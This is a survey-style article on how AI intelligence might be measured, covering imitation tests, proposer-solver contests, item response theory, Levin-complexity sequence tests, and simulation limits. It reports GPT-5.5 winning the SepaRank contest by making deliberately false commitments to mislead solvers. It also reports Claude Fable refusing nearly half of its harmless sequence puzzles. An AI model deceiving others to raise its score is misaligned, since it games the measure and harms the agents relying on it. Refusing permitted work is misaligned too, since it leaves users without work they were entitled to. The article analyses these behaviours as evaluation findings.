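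The ranking the definition produces is much less tidy than the scores. At the strictest threshold, $\varepsilon = 0$, just under 60% of the chains in which A ranked at least as high as B, and B as C, were transitive. GPT-5.4 and Gemini were not comparable, since each recognised the other's imitation slightly more often than chance. Raising $\varepsilon$ makes more chains transitive, but at $\varepsilon = 1/2$ every agent ranks at least as high as every other, so every chain is trivially transitive.

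Chance accounts for some of the failures. Each comparison uses 50 to 80 trials, so the judge's measured success can easily be 7 percentage points too high or too low. A judge facing a perfect imitator would score above 50% by luck nearly half the time, which counts as a failure to imitate at the strictest threshold. The 60% is evidence of a real order only if it is well above the share of model pairs that passed the test, because chains would be transitive about that often if the results followed no pattern.

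Interviewing a copy of the target left the overall ranking broadly the same but affected individual pairs inconsistently. Gemini's imitation of Claude Opus went from clearly detectable to almost undetectable, but its imitation of Mistral Large got worse, apparently because some interviews led models to exaggerate their targets' mannerisms. In a smaller experiment on conversation length, Claude Opus was right about Gemini 40% of the time with one question and 90% of the time with three or more.

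### Style or ability

Critics of Turing's original test have long argued that it rewards human mannerisms rather than general ability. The same objection applies here, since a judge might recognise another copy of itself by a favourite phrase. Mitropolsky and colleagues examined 2,817 conversations from both versions of the test. The judge asked at least one question about identity, style or similar giveaways in 88.5% of them. It asked at least one about science, mathematics, logic, programming or facts in 62.6%, but it asked such questions without any about identity or style in only 7.2%. Human judges in recent Turing tests relied on ability even less, using logic or mathematics in about 3% of conversations.

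These counts show what the judges asked, but not which answers decided the verdict. To find out, Mitropolsky and colleagues told some judges to ignore style and identity and to ask at least one question that tested ability. Others also had to make their questions as hard as they could while still being able to check the answers. The table shows how often the judge caught the imitator:

| Imitator and judge | Original instructions | Style banned | Style banned, hard questions |
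|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini imitating Claude Opus | 55% | 4% | 20% |
| Qwen3 32B imitating Claude Opus | 96% | 28% | 60% |
| Ministral 8B imitating Claude Opus | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B imitating Gemini | 100% | 88% | 60% |

The most telling case is Qwen3 32B, which is far below Claude Opus on the leaderboard. When Opus had to ignore style, it accepted nearly three-quarters of Qwen's imitations. Evidently, either Opus had originally relied on style to beat Qwen, or its questions were not hard enough. Against Ministral 8B, the weakest of the nine, questions about ability were enough.

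Mitropolsky and colleagues found that most of the other pairings they retested were stable, and they conclude that style matters for some pairs but doesn't explain the whole pattern. That conclusion is fair for the broad division between strong and weak models. For comparing two particular models, the objection about style is largely right, because a ban on style can make detection that was nearly certain fail often. An agent can also pass the test by imitating its target, without simulating it.

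### Paying for questions that separate

In another kind of contest, the agents set each other problems. In the simplest version, an agent scores whenever its opponent can't solve its problem. An agent can then win by asking "What number am I thinking of?", which intelligence doesn't help the opponent answer.

When agents set each other problems, a weak agent could beat a much more capable one even if every problem must have a checkable answer. It could multiply two enormous prime numbers and ask its opponent to find them from the product. The multiplication is easy, but no known method recovers the primes quickly on an ordinary computer.

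In 2026 researchers proposed a contest called SepaRank, which should give no reward for such questions. One agent, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer. Several other agents, the solvers, each state the probability that the committed answer is "yes". SepaRank rewards the proposer more when the solvers' probabilities vary more widely, and it scores each solver by the squared difference between its probability and the committed answer, as in a forecasting contest.

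Suppose five solvers answer 90%, 90%, 90%, 20% and 10%. The variance is 0.136, more than half of the highest possible value. If a question is so easy that all five answer 99%, the variance is zero. It is also zero for "Is the number I am thinking of even?", because sensible solvers all answer 50%. The same goes for a question about the last digit of a hidden prime factor. To score above zero, a proposer has to find a question that some solvers can answer and others can't, which requires some understanding of what the solvers know.

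This reasoning assumes that solvers give probabilities near 50% when they are guessing, which weak models often fail to do. GPT-4o-mini was confidently wrong 40% of the time, and its average penalty was 0.388, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% to every question. If some solvers guess confidently, a question about private information does produce a spread, and the proposer benefits.

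### What eleven models did with SepaRank

Eleven language models from five companies played ten games of 20 rounds each. In each round, every model posed one question to five others. In one version of the game, the question was in ordinary English. In the other, the proposer wrote a short computer program and committed to a prediction of its output, which the researchers could check by running the program.

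GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 came first and second in both versions, and GPT-4o-mini came last. The rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with an average of conventional tests (1 would be perfect agreement), but lower correlations with some individual tests, such as 0.70 with a mathematics competition. The models did little or no reasoning before answering, to keep costs down. That probably explains why Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did badly, since both improved in a later run with reasoning.

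In the version with programs, 87% of the commitments were true, but the false ones earned their proposers 2.4 times as much. If a program outputs 1 and the proposer commits to 0, solvers who work out the program's output will confidently answer 1, while those who suspect a trick will answer 0 or hedge. The proposer is rewarded for this spread in answers. GPT-5.5 won overall and was the least honest, alternating between true and false commitments for nearly identical programs. Claude Opus 4.8 made true commitments 97.5% of the time and explained the computation in most of its programs. It finished lower than its results elsewhere would suggest.

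A false commitment most penalizes solvers who solved the problem correctly and trusted the proposer. A solver who is 99% sure of the true output receives a penalty of 0.98, almost the maximum. A model's score therefore depends partly on how well it deceives others and anticipates deception. Those are abilities too, and SepaRank's designers meant it to reward understanding of other agents. But if a helpful model ranks below an equally capable deceptive one, the ranking measures choice of strategy as well as intelligence.

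Solvers can defend themselves when they are shown the proposer's name. In a further run that showed it, after one player had asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no", Qwen 3.7-Max responded to that player's later questions with 50%. If every solver did so, the player would get no credit, even for good questions. Where the answer is checkable, SepaRank could also give no credit for false commitments, but it would then need a judge, which its designers wanted to avoid.

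### Contests with a limited judge

Judges may still be useful if they only have to check specific objections. Even when no available expert can confirm every line of a 50-page proof, an expert can often check a single objection that identifies a line and explains what is wrong with it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) base a contest on this difference in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*. They count an answer as correct if no opponent has made a specific objection to it that a judge upholds. The conference version, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, compares this to a courtroom, where the challenger has to show that the answer is wrong.

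The contest has two stages. In the first, one model writes a question and its own answer, and a second model may object to either. If the judges uphold the objection, the question is dropped. This removes the reward that SepaRank allowed for false answers. In the second stage, the second model gives its own answer, and the first either accepts it or attacks it. The second model wins if its answer is accepted or survives the attack, and loses if it can't answer or the judges uphold the attack. Models outside the dispute act as judges, and people decide when the judges disagree.

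A vague or unanswerable question should fail at the first stage. The factoring question would pass, because the setter can produce the two primes and anyone can multiply them to check the answer. But it would have limited effect on the ratings, because Marro and colleagues use a version of the Elo formula that treats the question as the solver's opponent. A solver's chance of answering successfully depends on its rating minus the question's difficulty, which they estimate from the results. A question that no solver answers successfully gets a high difficulty and hardly affects the comparison between solvers.

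Eight language models competed in 44 areas of mathematics, with one question per model and area, which gave 2,464 pairs of questions and answers. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, wrote a valid question in only 8 areas, even with five attempts at each. Four models formed a group at the top of the ratings, and GPT-3.5 came last. Ratings based on some of the questions predicted 92% of the results on the rest, compared with 65% for a method that ignored which models were competing. The ranking also agreed fairly well with results from three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85.

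Weak models were good judges. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human verdict on 93% of disputes, slightly more often than GPT-5.2 did, and replacing the people with any one of the models hardly changed the ratings. This suggests that a judge can be much less capable than the contestants. The evidence is weaker because the human judges were allowed to consult language models. High agreement is also easier to reach if most disputes deserve the same verdict.

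The method works only where someone can independently verify a mistake, such as a false step in a proof or a program's failure on a test. A weak argument in an essay on ethics may contain no such mistake. Better critics may also later find a mistake in an answer that no critic can fault today, so even a verdict of "correct" depends on who took part in the contest.

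## Measuring agents with tests of graded difficulty

Contest ratings compare players only with one another, so someone comes first even in a group of poor players. A test gives every agent the same questions, and if those questions are graded by difficulty, the results also show how hard a problem each agent can handle. But someone has to grade the questions first, usually by watching people or machines try to answer them.

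### Item response theory

Psychologists often grade questions with item response theory, which puts test takers and questions on the same scale. Its standard formula for the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the person's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. This is the Elo formula with the question as the opponent, which Marro and colleagues also used.

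If a question has $b = 1$ and $a = 1$, a person of ability 0 has a 27% chance of answering it correctly, and people of abilities 1, 2 and 3 have chances of 50%, 73% and 88%. Plotted against ability, these chances form an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. If $a$ were 3, the curve would be steeper, with chances of 5% at ability 0 and 95% at ability 2.

Testers estimate a question's difficulty from people's answers. If 1,000 people of ability 0 try a question and 269 get it right, the difficulty that fits best is 1. If none of them gets it right, a difficulty of 10 fits well, since it makes 1,000 failures 96% likely. But any higher number fits even better, so the results show only that the question is very hard. As Hernández-Orallo points out, methods of this kind can't grade a question that nobody has solved yet. They therefore can't provide a graded test for machines that are more capable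 than any existing test taker.

### Why scores mostly give only an order

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right. Suppose Ann can answer questions up to level 3, Bob up to level 4 and Carl up to level 5. On a test with ten questions at each level from 1 to 10, they score 30%, 40% and 50%. On a second test, with 10 questions in total across levels 1 to 3, 60 at level 4, 10 at level 5 and 20 above that, they score 10%, 70% and 80%. Both tests put the three in the same order, but Bob's lead over Ann is 10 percentage points on the first and 60 on the second.

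*FrontierMath* is a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. According to *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but the scores are only ordinal.

Item response theory appears to solve this problem, because it estimates abilities as numbers with distances between them. The research group Epoch AI uses it to combine about 50 benchmarks into one index of AI capability. But the distances come from the formula, as Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues. One can see this by writing $A = e^{\theta}$ and $B = e^{b}$. With $a = 1$, the formula becomes

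$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{A}{A + B}$$

and every prediction stays the same. Abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale are 1, 2.7 and 7.4 on the new one, so the two equal gaps become 1.7 and 4.7. No set of test results can determine which scale has the right gaps.

The choice of scale affects how fast AI seems to be improving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. Lewis notes that if capability is proportional to the time horizon, that one update was a larger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was one of many modest steps, at about 1.3 doublings.

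### Levin complexity as a measure of search

A way round the dependence on test takers is to calculate difficulty from the problem itself. Kolmogorov complexity is unsuitable, partly because no program can work it out for every object. In 1973 Leonid Levin proposed a version that also counts running time:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 \tau(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

The only new term is $\tau(p)$, the number of steps that program $p$ takes. A 20-bit program that takes about 1,000 steps and a 10-bit program that takes about a million both give a complexity of 30 bits.

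The sum measures search effort because it is roughly the logarithm of the time a systematic search takes. Suppose an agent can recognise the right program but has no idea what it is. Levin's method takes turns running all programs, and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. A 20-bit program gets about a millionth of the time, so if it needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about a billion. The base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30, which is the complexity in bits, and each extra bit of complexity doubles the search time. No general method is faster by more than a constant factor, although that factor can be enormous.

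Levin complexity is computable. Once a search has found a program with a total of 30 bits, only programs with a smaller total could do better. There are finitely many of these, each with a limit on its steps, so the search ends even if some of them would run forever.

The figure is an upper bound on how hard the problem is for an agent that already has relevant knowledge. For example, someone who knows the months of the year doesn't need to search for them.

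### How C-test ONE makes its questions

In their 1998 C-test, Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used complexity to grade letter series like those in IQ tests, with a very simple computer as the reference machine. They accepted a series only if no equally simple pattern continued it differently. For example, *a, b, b, c, c* fails because the next letter is *c* if the pattern is "the first letter once, the second twice, the third three times", but *d* if it is "one *a*, then every later letter twice".

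Hernández-Orallo's new version, C-test ONE, uses a language model as the reference machine, so that a question's difficulty reflects human knowledge. The model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and the text's information content in bits is $-\log_2$ of that probability. A phrase with a probability of one in a million contains about 20 bits. The main reference model is Qwen3-14B, a small model with 14 billion parameters.

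Each question is built from its answer. Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, makes up a pattern and writes out the sequence. One pattern cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week: *1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday* and so on. Gemini then works out the sequence from scratch several times to check that the pattern always produces the same terms.

The next step is to look for rival patterns, which begin with the same terms but continue differently. Gemini writes some, others are generated automatically (such as repeating the visible terms forever), and Qwen3-14B assigns each a description length in bits. The shortest description of the Michelin sequence is 131.5 bits long. A rival disqualifies the question if its description is at most 20.6 bits longer, which is the length of the shortest phrase that adds an exception to a rule. With five terms visible, a rival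 that repeats them takes only 138.9 bits, so five terms are too few. With 13 visible, the rival with the shortest description takes 165 bits and the question passes.

Qwen3-14B then has to continue the sequence correctly, with a hint if it needs one. Without a hint, it gave *sweet* after the fourth taste, because the visible terms show only four. The hint "basic tastes" didn't change this, but with "5 basic tastes" it got the next 20 terms right. That hint adds 31.6 bits to the question's difficulty, and the 1,184 tokens the model used to reach the answer add $\log_2 1{,}184$, or 10.2 bits, for a total of 41.8 bits. The models taking the test have to give the next five terms without a hint, and their most common mistake was to leave out the fifth taste, umami.

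Harder questions have patterns that are harder to guess. One begins *red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71*. The colours are snooker balls in order of value. Each number is found by multiplying the ball's value by its position in the sequence, squaring the result, adding up the digits, adding the position, reversing the digits, and halving the result if it is even. For the fourth term, 4 × 4 is 16, its square is 256, the digits add up to 13, adding 4 gives 17, and reversing that gives 71. No short hint helped Qwen3-14B, which needed the full recipe, so the difficulty is 303 bits. None of the twelve examinees solved it in three attempts each.

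In the snooker question, the solver has to discover all the steps together, so each extra step multiplies the number of possible recipes to search. This differs from stringing easy steps together. Ten additions in a row are harder than one only because there are more chances to slip. The snooker question does require more search as steps are added, but we learn little from it about abilities that don't consist of searching for hidden rules.

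### Twelve models take the test

Gemini proposed 151 sequences, and 51 remained with a certified difficulty after all the checks. Hernández-Orallo fitted a logistic curve of success rate against difficulty, in bits, to each examinee's results, and defined the examinee's ability as the difficulty at which its success rate is 50%. The table gives the difficulties at which the fitted rate is two-thirds and one-third, and the ability is halfway between them.

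| Model | Two-thirds correct at | One-third correct at |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 bits | 190 bits |
| Claude Opus 5 | 119 | 182 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 171 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 113 | 168 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 116 | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 104 | 161 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88 | 131 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 81 | 123 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 | 105 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59 | 94 |
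| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 11 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8 | 10 |

The figures for Fable are unreliable. It refused to answer in almost half of its attempts, perhaps because a safety filter mistook the cryptic sequences for attempts to trick the model. Hernández-Orallo then used a version in which another model answers the requests Fable refuses, and that model seems to have written about two-fifths of the replies.

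Difficulty in bits had a rank correlation of −0.79 with the success rate, so more models tended to fail the harder questions. But the correlation was −0.70 when difficulty was just the number of characters in the description with the lowest Levin complexity, and −0.78 when difficulty left out running time. The logarithm of the running time never added more than about 14 bits, so the experiment hardly tests whether Levin complexity is a better measure of difficulty than program length alone.

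The models' abilities had a rank correlation of +0.76 with Epoch's index, which covers ten of the twelve models. The index combines many other benchmarks, so a test of sequences alone gives a ranking similar to that of much broader tests.

The hardest question has a difficulty of 380 bits, 190 bits above the point where GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate falls to one-third. Questions in this range could be used to measure stronger models, but there are only ten of them. GPT-5.6 Sol answered them correctly in 27% of its attempts, and it solved two of them more often than not. With so few questions, its true success rate there could be anywhere from 3% to 56%, so it is uncertain where the range begins.

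### A weaker examiner

Qwen3-14B is clearly weaker than the best examinees. It solved 21 of 28 easier questions without hints, while six examinees solved more than 90%. It can still certify questions that they fail to solve, because following a rule is easier than discovering it, just as checking a solution to an NP problem is easier than finding one. The experiment shows that an examiner can set and grade problems that it couldn't solve.

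The examiner can't be arbitrarily weak. When the smaller Qwen3-8B served as the reference model, it failed to follow many of the complex rules. It certified only 32 questions and reached a maximum of 190 bits, so its scale was too short to measure the strongest models. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which invented the patterns, is also almost as capable as the best examinee by the test's own measure, so the experiment doesn't show that a much weaker model could invent suitable questions.

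*Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* (2025) argues that an examiner can't rank another agent's intelligence, meaning its success across everything it encounters, both accurately and efficiently unless the two are cognitively close. C-test ONE doesn't refute this argument, because it avoids the difficulty by testing one kind of problem with a known answer. All its questions are sequences described in English, mostly with Western cultural references, and it provides no way to grade an essay, a negotiation or an answer to an unsolved scientific question.

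A sequence's difficulty in bits also depends on the reference model. One sequence spells the months backwards, keeps the first three letters and adds a number, as in *yra1, yra2, hcr3*. Its difficulty is 50 bits for Qwen3-14B, which needed only the hint "Month names reversed", but 114 for Qwen3-8B and 128 for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which both needed the whole rule. The examinees' ranking hardly changed between reference models (rank correlations were 0.92 to 0.99). But all three are small language models, so this doesn't show how a very different reference machine would rank the examinees.

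Hernández-Orallo also found that switching from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-8B multiplied all the abilities by about 1.46, much as switching from metres to feet multiplies every length by 3.28. This supports his claim that bits form a ratio scale, but it doesn't show that a ratio of bits is a ratio of intelligence. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability is about 160 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's is about 77. Each extra bit doubles the number of search steps, so Sol would be about twice as intelligent as Flash-Lite if intelligence were measured in bits, but about $10^{25}$ times as intelligent if it were measured in steps.

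### Eighteen scales instead of one

A test that uses only sequences, however accurate, would not measure an agent's other abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) uses 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, both of which make any question harder.

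A written rubric for each scale describes levels from 0 to 5 and above, with examples. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models and estimated each model's ability on each scale from how its success rate changed with the level.

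The result is a profile of the model's level on each ability. If a model's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model should fail because its second ability is too low. An overall score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, can't be used to predict which questions a model will get wrong. Predictions based on the levels were more accurate than those of systems trained directly on the text of the questions, especially for new kinds of task.

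Larger models mainly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. Many benchmarks required abilities other than the ones their designers wanted to measure.

A rubric can grade a question that no model has solved, which item response theory can't do. But the grade depends on the judgement of whoever applies the rubric, and level 4 in logic may not be as demanding as level 4 in history.

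### Scales based on all of humanity

Romero and colleagues want to make the levels comparable by tying them to the share $p$ of the world's population that could answer a question:

$$L = -\log_B p$$

If the base $B$ is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. One person in 10,000 could then answer a level 4 question, whether in logic or in history. Zhou and colleagues earlier used a tenfold drop per level in the share of people who succeed as a rule of thumb, and Romero and colleagues estimate the base separately for each ability.

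Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so researchers start from tests such as PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. They give a language model a question, the share of test takers who answered it correctly and a description of those test takers. The model then estimates what share of the world's population would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, language and forgetting. To check the method, the researchers had the model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best versions made small errors. But this is easier than predicting the results of billions of people who are unlike any of the participants. On scales adjusted with these estimates, current AI models rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

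These levels measure how rare an ability is, not how large it is. Suppose men's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm. One man in ten is taller than about 184 cm, one in a hundred is taller than 191, and one in a thousand is taller than 197. Each step makes the height ten times as rare but adds fewer centimetres than the last. The scale also has a highest finite level. With a base of 10, a question that only one living person can answer is at about level 9.9, and one that nobody can answer has no finite level. Item response theory has the same limitation, but here the test takers are all of humanity.

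### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject any single ranking. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that it "defies nonarbitrary reduction to a single linear quantity". Producing one number requires dividing all possible goals and environments into types and giving each type a weight, and equally plausible formulas might give the same system very different scores.

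Using humans as the standard is still arbitrary. People succeed in a narrow range of environments and fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. They can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI strange because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from that of people, with superhuman ability in some tasks and surprising mistakes in others.

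Changes that no person can see may lead an image classifier to mislabel a picture, and critics take such mistakes as proof that it understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They likewise argue that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that accompany such a score in people.

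### The general factor

The main reply to this argument is that abilities tend to be correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he attributed this to a general factor of intelligence, now called *g*. When abilities are closely correlated, one number can summarise them with little loss, and the exact weight given to each ability has little effect on the ranking.

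Language models show a similar pattern. Researchers look for it with factor analysis, which finds a small number of underlying quantities that would explain the correlations between many tests. Zhou and colleagues describe two such analyses. Ilić and a colleague found a single general factor, while Burnell and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

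However, a general factor describes a particular group. Among people, fast runners also tend to be good jumpers, so a single score for athletic ability makes some sense, but the same score might not be able to rank a cheetah against a dolphin. Lewis suggests that one number works fairly well for people because human brains are similar, and for language models because they are similar to one another. The correlations therefore support ranking people against people and language models against language models, but not ranking one kind of mind against another, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to.

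Their objection doesn't apply to every pair of agents, though. Suppose one agent's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and another's are 2, 3, 4 and 3. The second ranks higher whatever positive weights anyone chooses, even if the two are different kinds of system. The weights affect the ranking only when each agent is better at something. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats another in every environment, but their proof covers all computable environments, including ones designed to punish a particular agent. It doesn't rule out such rankings on a limited list of abilities.

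The general factor is also too imprecise to rank similar models. In C-test ONE, the abilities of the six strongest examinees spanned 27 bits, from about 133 to 160, and a model's ability could differ by as much as 26 bits from what its score on Epoch's index would predict. That is precise enough to rank GPT-5.6 Sol above Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about 70 bits behind, but not to rank the top six.

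## Whether a simulator must match the agents it simulates

C-test ONE showed that a language model can grade problems it could not solve. Similarly, a very simple machine can run an agent far more capable than the machine appears to be, because some such machines are universal, meaning they can run any program given enough time and memory.

Rule 110, for example, works on a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 0 if it and its right-hand neighbour both hold 0, or if it and both its neighbours hold 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. Matthew Cook proved that this rule can run any program if the row is long enough and starts with the right pattern, so it can simulate a brain if the brain's activity is computable.

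### Running a mind by hand

A person with a pencil and enough paper can also run any program. Suppose a clerk has a complete description of a mathematician's brain and the rules for updating it, and that calculating one second of the brain's activity takes $10^{15}$ steps, or ten for each of the $10^{14}$ signals in the rough count. At one step a second, without breaks, the clerk needs about 32 million years to calculate that second. Writing down one number for each connection between neurons, with 1,000 numbers to a sheet, takes 100 billion sheets, which would make a stack about 10,000 kilometres high.

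The clerk doesn't have to understand any of this. If the mathematician is in the middle of a proof, the clerk will eventually finish it by doing arithmetic, perhaps without noticing that there is a proof. The clerk could also change some of the numbers, but that doesn't mean the clerk knows which change would steer the mathematician in a particular direction.

Whether the clerk is now as capable as the mathematician depends on what counts as the agent. The clerk alone still can't prove the theorem, but the clerk, the rules and the paper together give the mathematician's answers. The Legg-Hutter score counts rounds, not seconds, so this combined system scores as high as the mathematician. Mitropolsky's imitation test also ignores how long an agent takes to answer, so the system would pass it if the judge were patient enough. But with any realistic time limit the system is nearly useless, because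 it is too slow for simple tasks such as catching a falling cup.

### The cost of keeping pace

A simulator usually needs a faster machine to keep pace with the original, because it has to read each of the original's instructions, look up what it means and then carry it out. The extra work is called simulation overhead. If the simulator takes ten steps per instruction, a computer that performs 10 billion steps a second can keep pace with one that performs a billion.

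Simulation often adds only modest overhead. Turing defined computation in terms of simple machines that read and write symbols on a tape. In 1966 Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns showed that one universal machine with several tapes can reproduce $T$ steps of any other such machine in about $T \log T$ steps, times a constant that depends on the machine being simulated. For a billion steps, $\log_2 T$ is about 30, so the simulation takes about 30 times as many steps, multiplied by that constant.

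For quantum systems, the overhead can be enormous. The direct way to simulate $n$ quantum bits on an ordinary computer is to keep track of $2^n$ numbers. For 300 quantum bits, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ numbers. Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the observable universe could store only $10^{90}$ bits.

A simulator can save work by leaving out detail. *Simulation Inferences* cites a rough estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that simulating a world would take between $10^{33}$ and $10^{36}$ operations. The estimate is this low because it covers mainly the inhabitants' brains and assumes that the simulator fills in the rest of the world only where somebody looks. Even if a simulation took 100,000 times the upper estimate, Lloyd's ultimate laptop could run about 5 billion of them per second.

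### The time hierarchy theorem

To predict an agent, a simulator has to finish before the agent does. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, limits how often this is possible. It states, roughly, that for every time limit there is a problem that no program can solve within the limit but that some program can solve in slightly more time.

The proof is another diagonal argument. A program $D$ receives the code of another program $P$, runs $P$ on that code for up to $T$ steps, and gives the opposite answer if $P$ answers. $D$ therefore disagrees with every program that always answers within $T$ steps, at least when the input is that program's own code, so none of them can do the same job as $D$. $D$ itself takes somewhat more than $T$ steps because of the simulation overhead.

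*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) extends this result to "deciders", which are systems that answer yes-or-no questions. If deciders have unlimited time, no program can predict all of them, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. If they have to answer within a time $T$, a program can predict them by running them. But Lloyd argues, in a passage quoted in *Free agency and determinism* (2021), that any general method of predicting them must take longer than $T$ for some decisions.

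Suppose a robot takes one second to decide whether to turn left, and has a program that can predict any one-second decision in half a second. The robot could run the program on itself and use the remaining half second to do the opposite. The prediction would then be wrong, so no such program can exist. Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel they have free will. They can't know what they will decide without, in effect, going through the whole decision.

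The theorem limits the number of steps a computer takes, not how fast it takes them. A computer ten times as fast as the robot could run a copy of it and finish first, and its prediction would be right as long as the robot didn't see it. To predict every agent that works at a certain speed, a simulator therefore has to be faster than those agents, but it doesn't need better algorithms. It doesn't need to be as complex as they are either, if someone gives it their code. Legg's bound on forecasters applies when the forecaster has to work out the rule from its observations.

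### Processes without short cuts

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its outcome with much less work than running it. Many processes are reducible. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to a million one at a time takes a million steps, but the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the same total in three operations. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems have no such shortcut, but the problems in its proof are contrived. Irreducibility is a conjecture for most natural processes.

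A process that looks irreducible may have a shortcut for someone who knows more about it. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that involves squaring a number about 80 trillion times, and after each squaring keeping only the remainder from division by a fixed number of about 600 digits. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 by doing all the squarings one after another, which took about three and a half years. Rivest could have found the answer in a few thousand steps, because he had made the fixed number by multiplying two primes, and anyone who knows those primes can skip almost all the squarings.

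### Whether understanding an agent requires simulating it

In 2010, members of the online forum LessWrong argued about this in the comments on *Dreams of AIXI*, a post by Jacob Cannell. Cannell concluded that simulation is the core of intelligence because AIXI considers every program that fits its observations. He expected agents to simulate the world, and everyone in it, increasingly accurately as they became more capable.

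One commenter objected that the universe is too small for a search through all possible programs. Lloyd's physical limits on computation support this. But an agent might still have to simulate the particular agents it wants to understand.

Another commenter also denied this, arguing that someone who examines a bank's software wants to know only a few things, such as whether it blocks unauthorised payments and whether money ever appears from nowhere. A mathematical proof can establish these properties without anyone running the software. Cannell replied that engineers have to simulate a chip with three billion transistors in detail before they build it, and that no general method can predict a program's output faster than running the program.

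The critic then wrote a short program to add up a list of numbers and, without ever running it, offered $10 to anyone who could find an input that made it fail. Another reader soon found one, a list that loops back to its own beginning, so the program never reaches the end. The critic pointed out that this reader hadn't needed to run the program either.

Cannell was right about predicting the complete output of an arbitrary program, but the critic was right that people usually want to know much less. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, limits the critic's approach. It states that no program can determine, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The critic answered that programmers can choose programs that are easy to check. That works for software they design themselves, but someone who studies a human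 brain or a trained neural network has to study it as it is. The looping list also shows that an argument about a program can miss an input nobody thought of.

Predictions don't need a proof, though. Most people can predict that a friend will come to dinner without simulating the friend's brain, and they are usually right.

### Predicting text and imitating it

Language models learn by predicting the next token of text that mostly comes from people. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that this task does not limit them to human-level ability, because predicting what somebody will write can take more ability than writing it.

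One of his examples uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is easy to calculate but extremely hard to reverse. Suppose a web page shows a hash followed by the text it came from, a random string of 20 letters. The page's author chose the letters first and then calculated the hash in a fraction of a second. To predict the letters, a reader has to work them out from the hash. There are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ possible strings, so a computer that tries a billion a second needs about 600 billion years to go through them all.

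An imitator can easily produce a similar page by choosing any 20 letters, calculating their hash and printing the two in the same order as the original. No judge could tell the pages apart. The predictor, however, has to find the particular letters that the author chose.

Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce. A person makes spelling mistakes without effort, but predicting which ones they will make requires detailed knowledge of that person. The results section of a scientific paper may report something that no scientist could have foreseen. A writer may spend hours on a sentence, while a language model performs only a fixed amount of computation before it predicts each token.

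Prediction can also be easier than production. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that $2^{67} - 1$ is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, after reportedly spending three years of Sundays finding those factors. If a page printed the two factors and then their product, a reader could predict the product with a few minutes of multiplication. Whether prediction is harder than production therefore depends on the order of the information.

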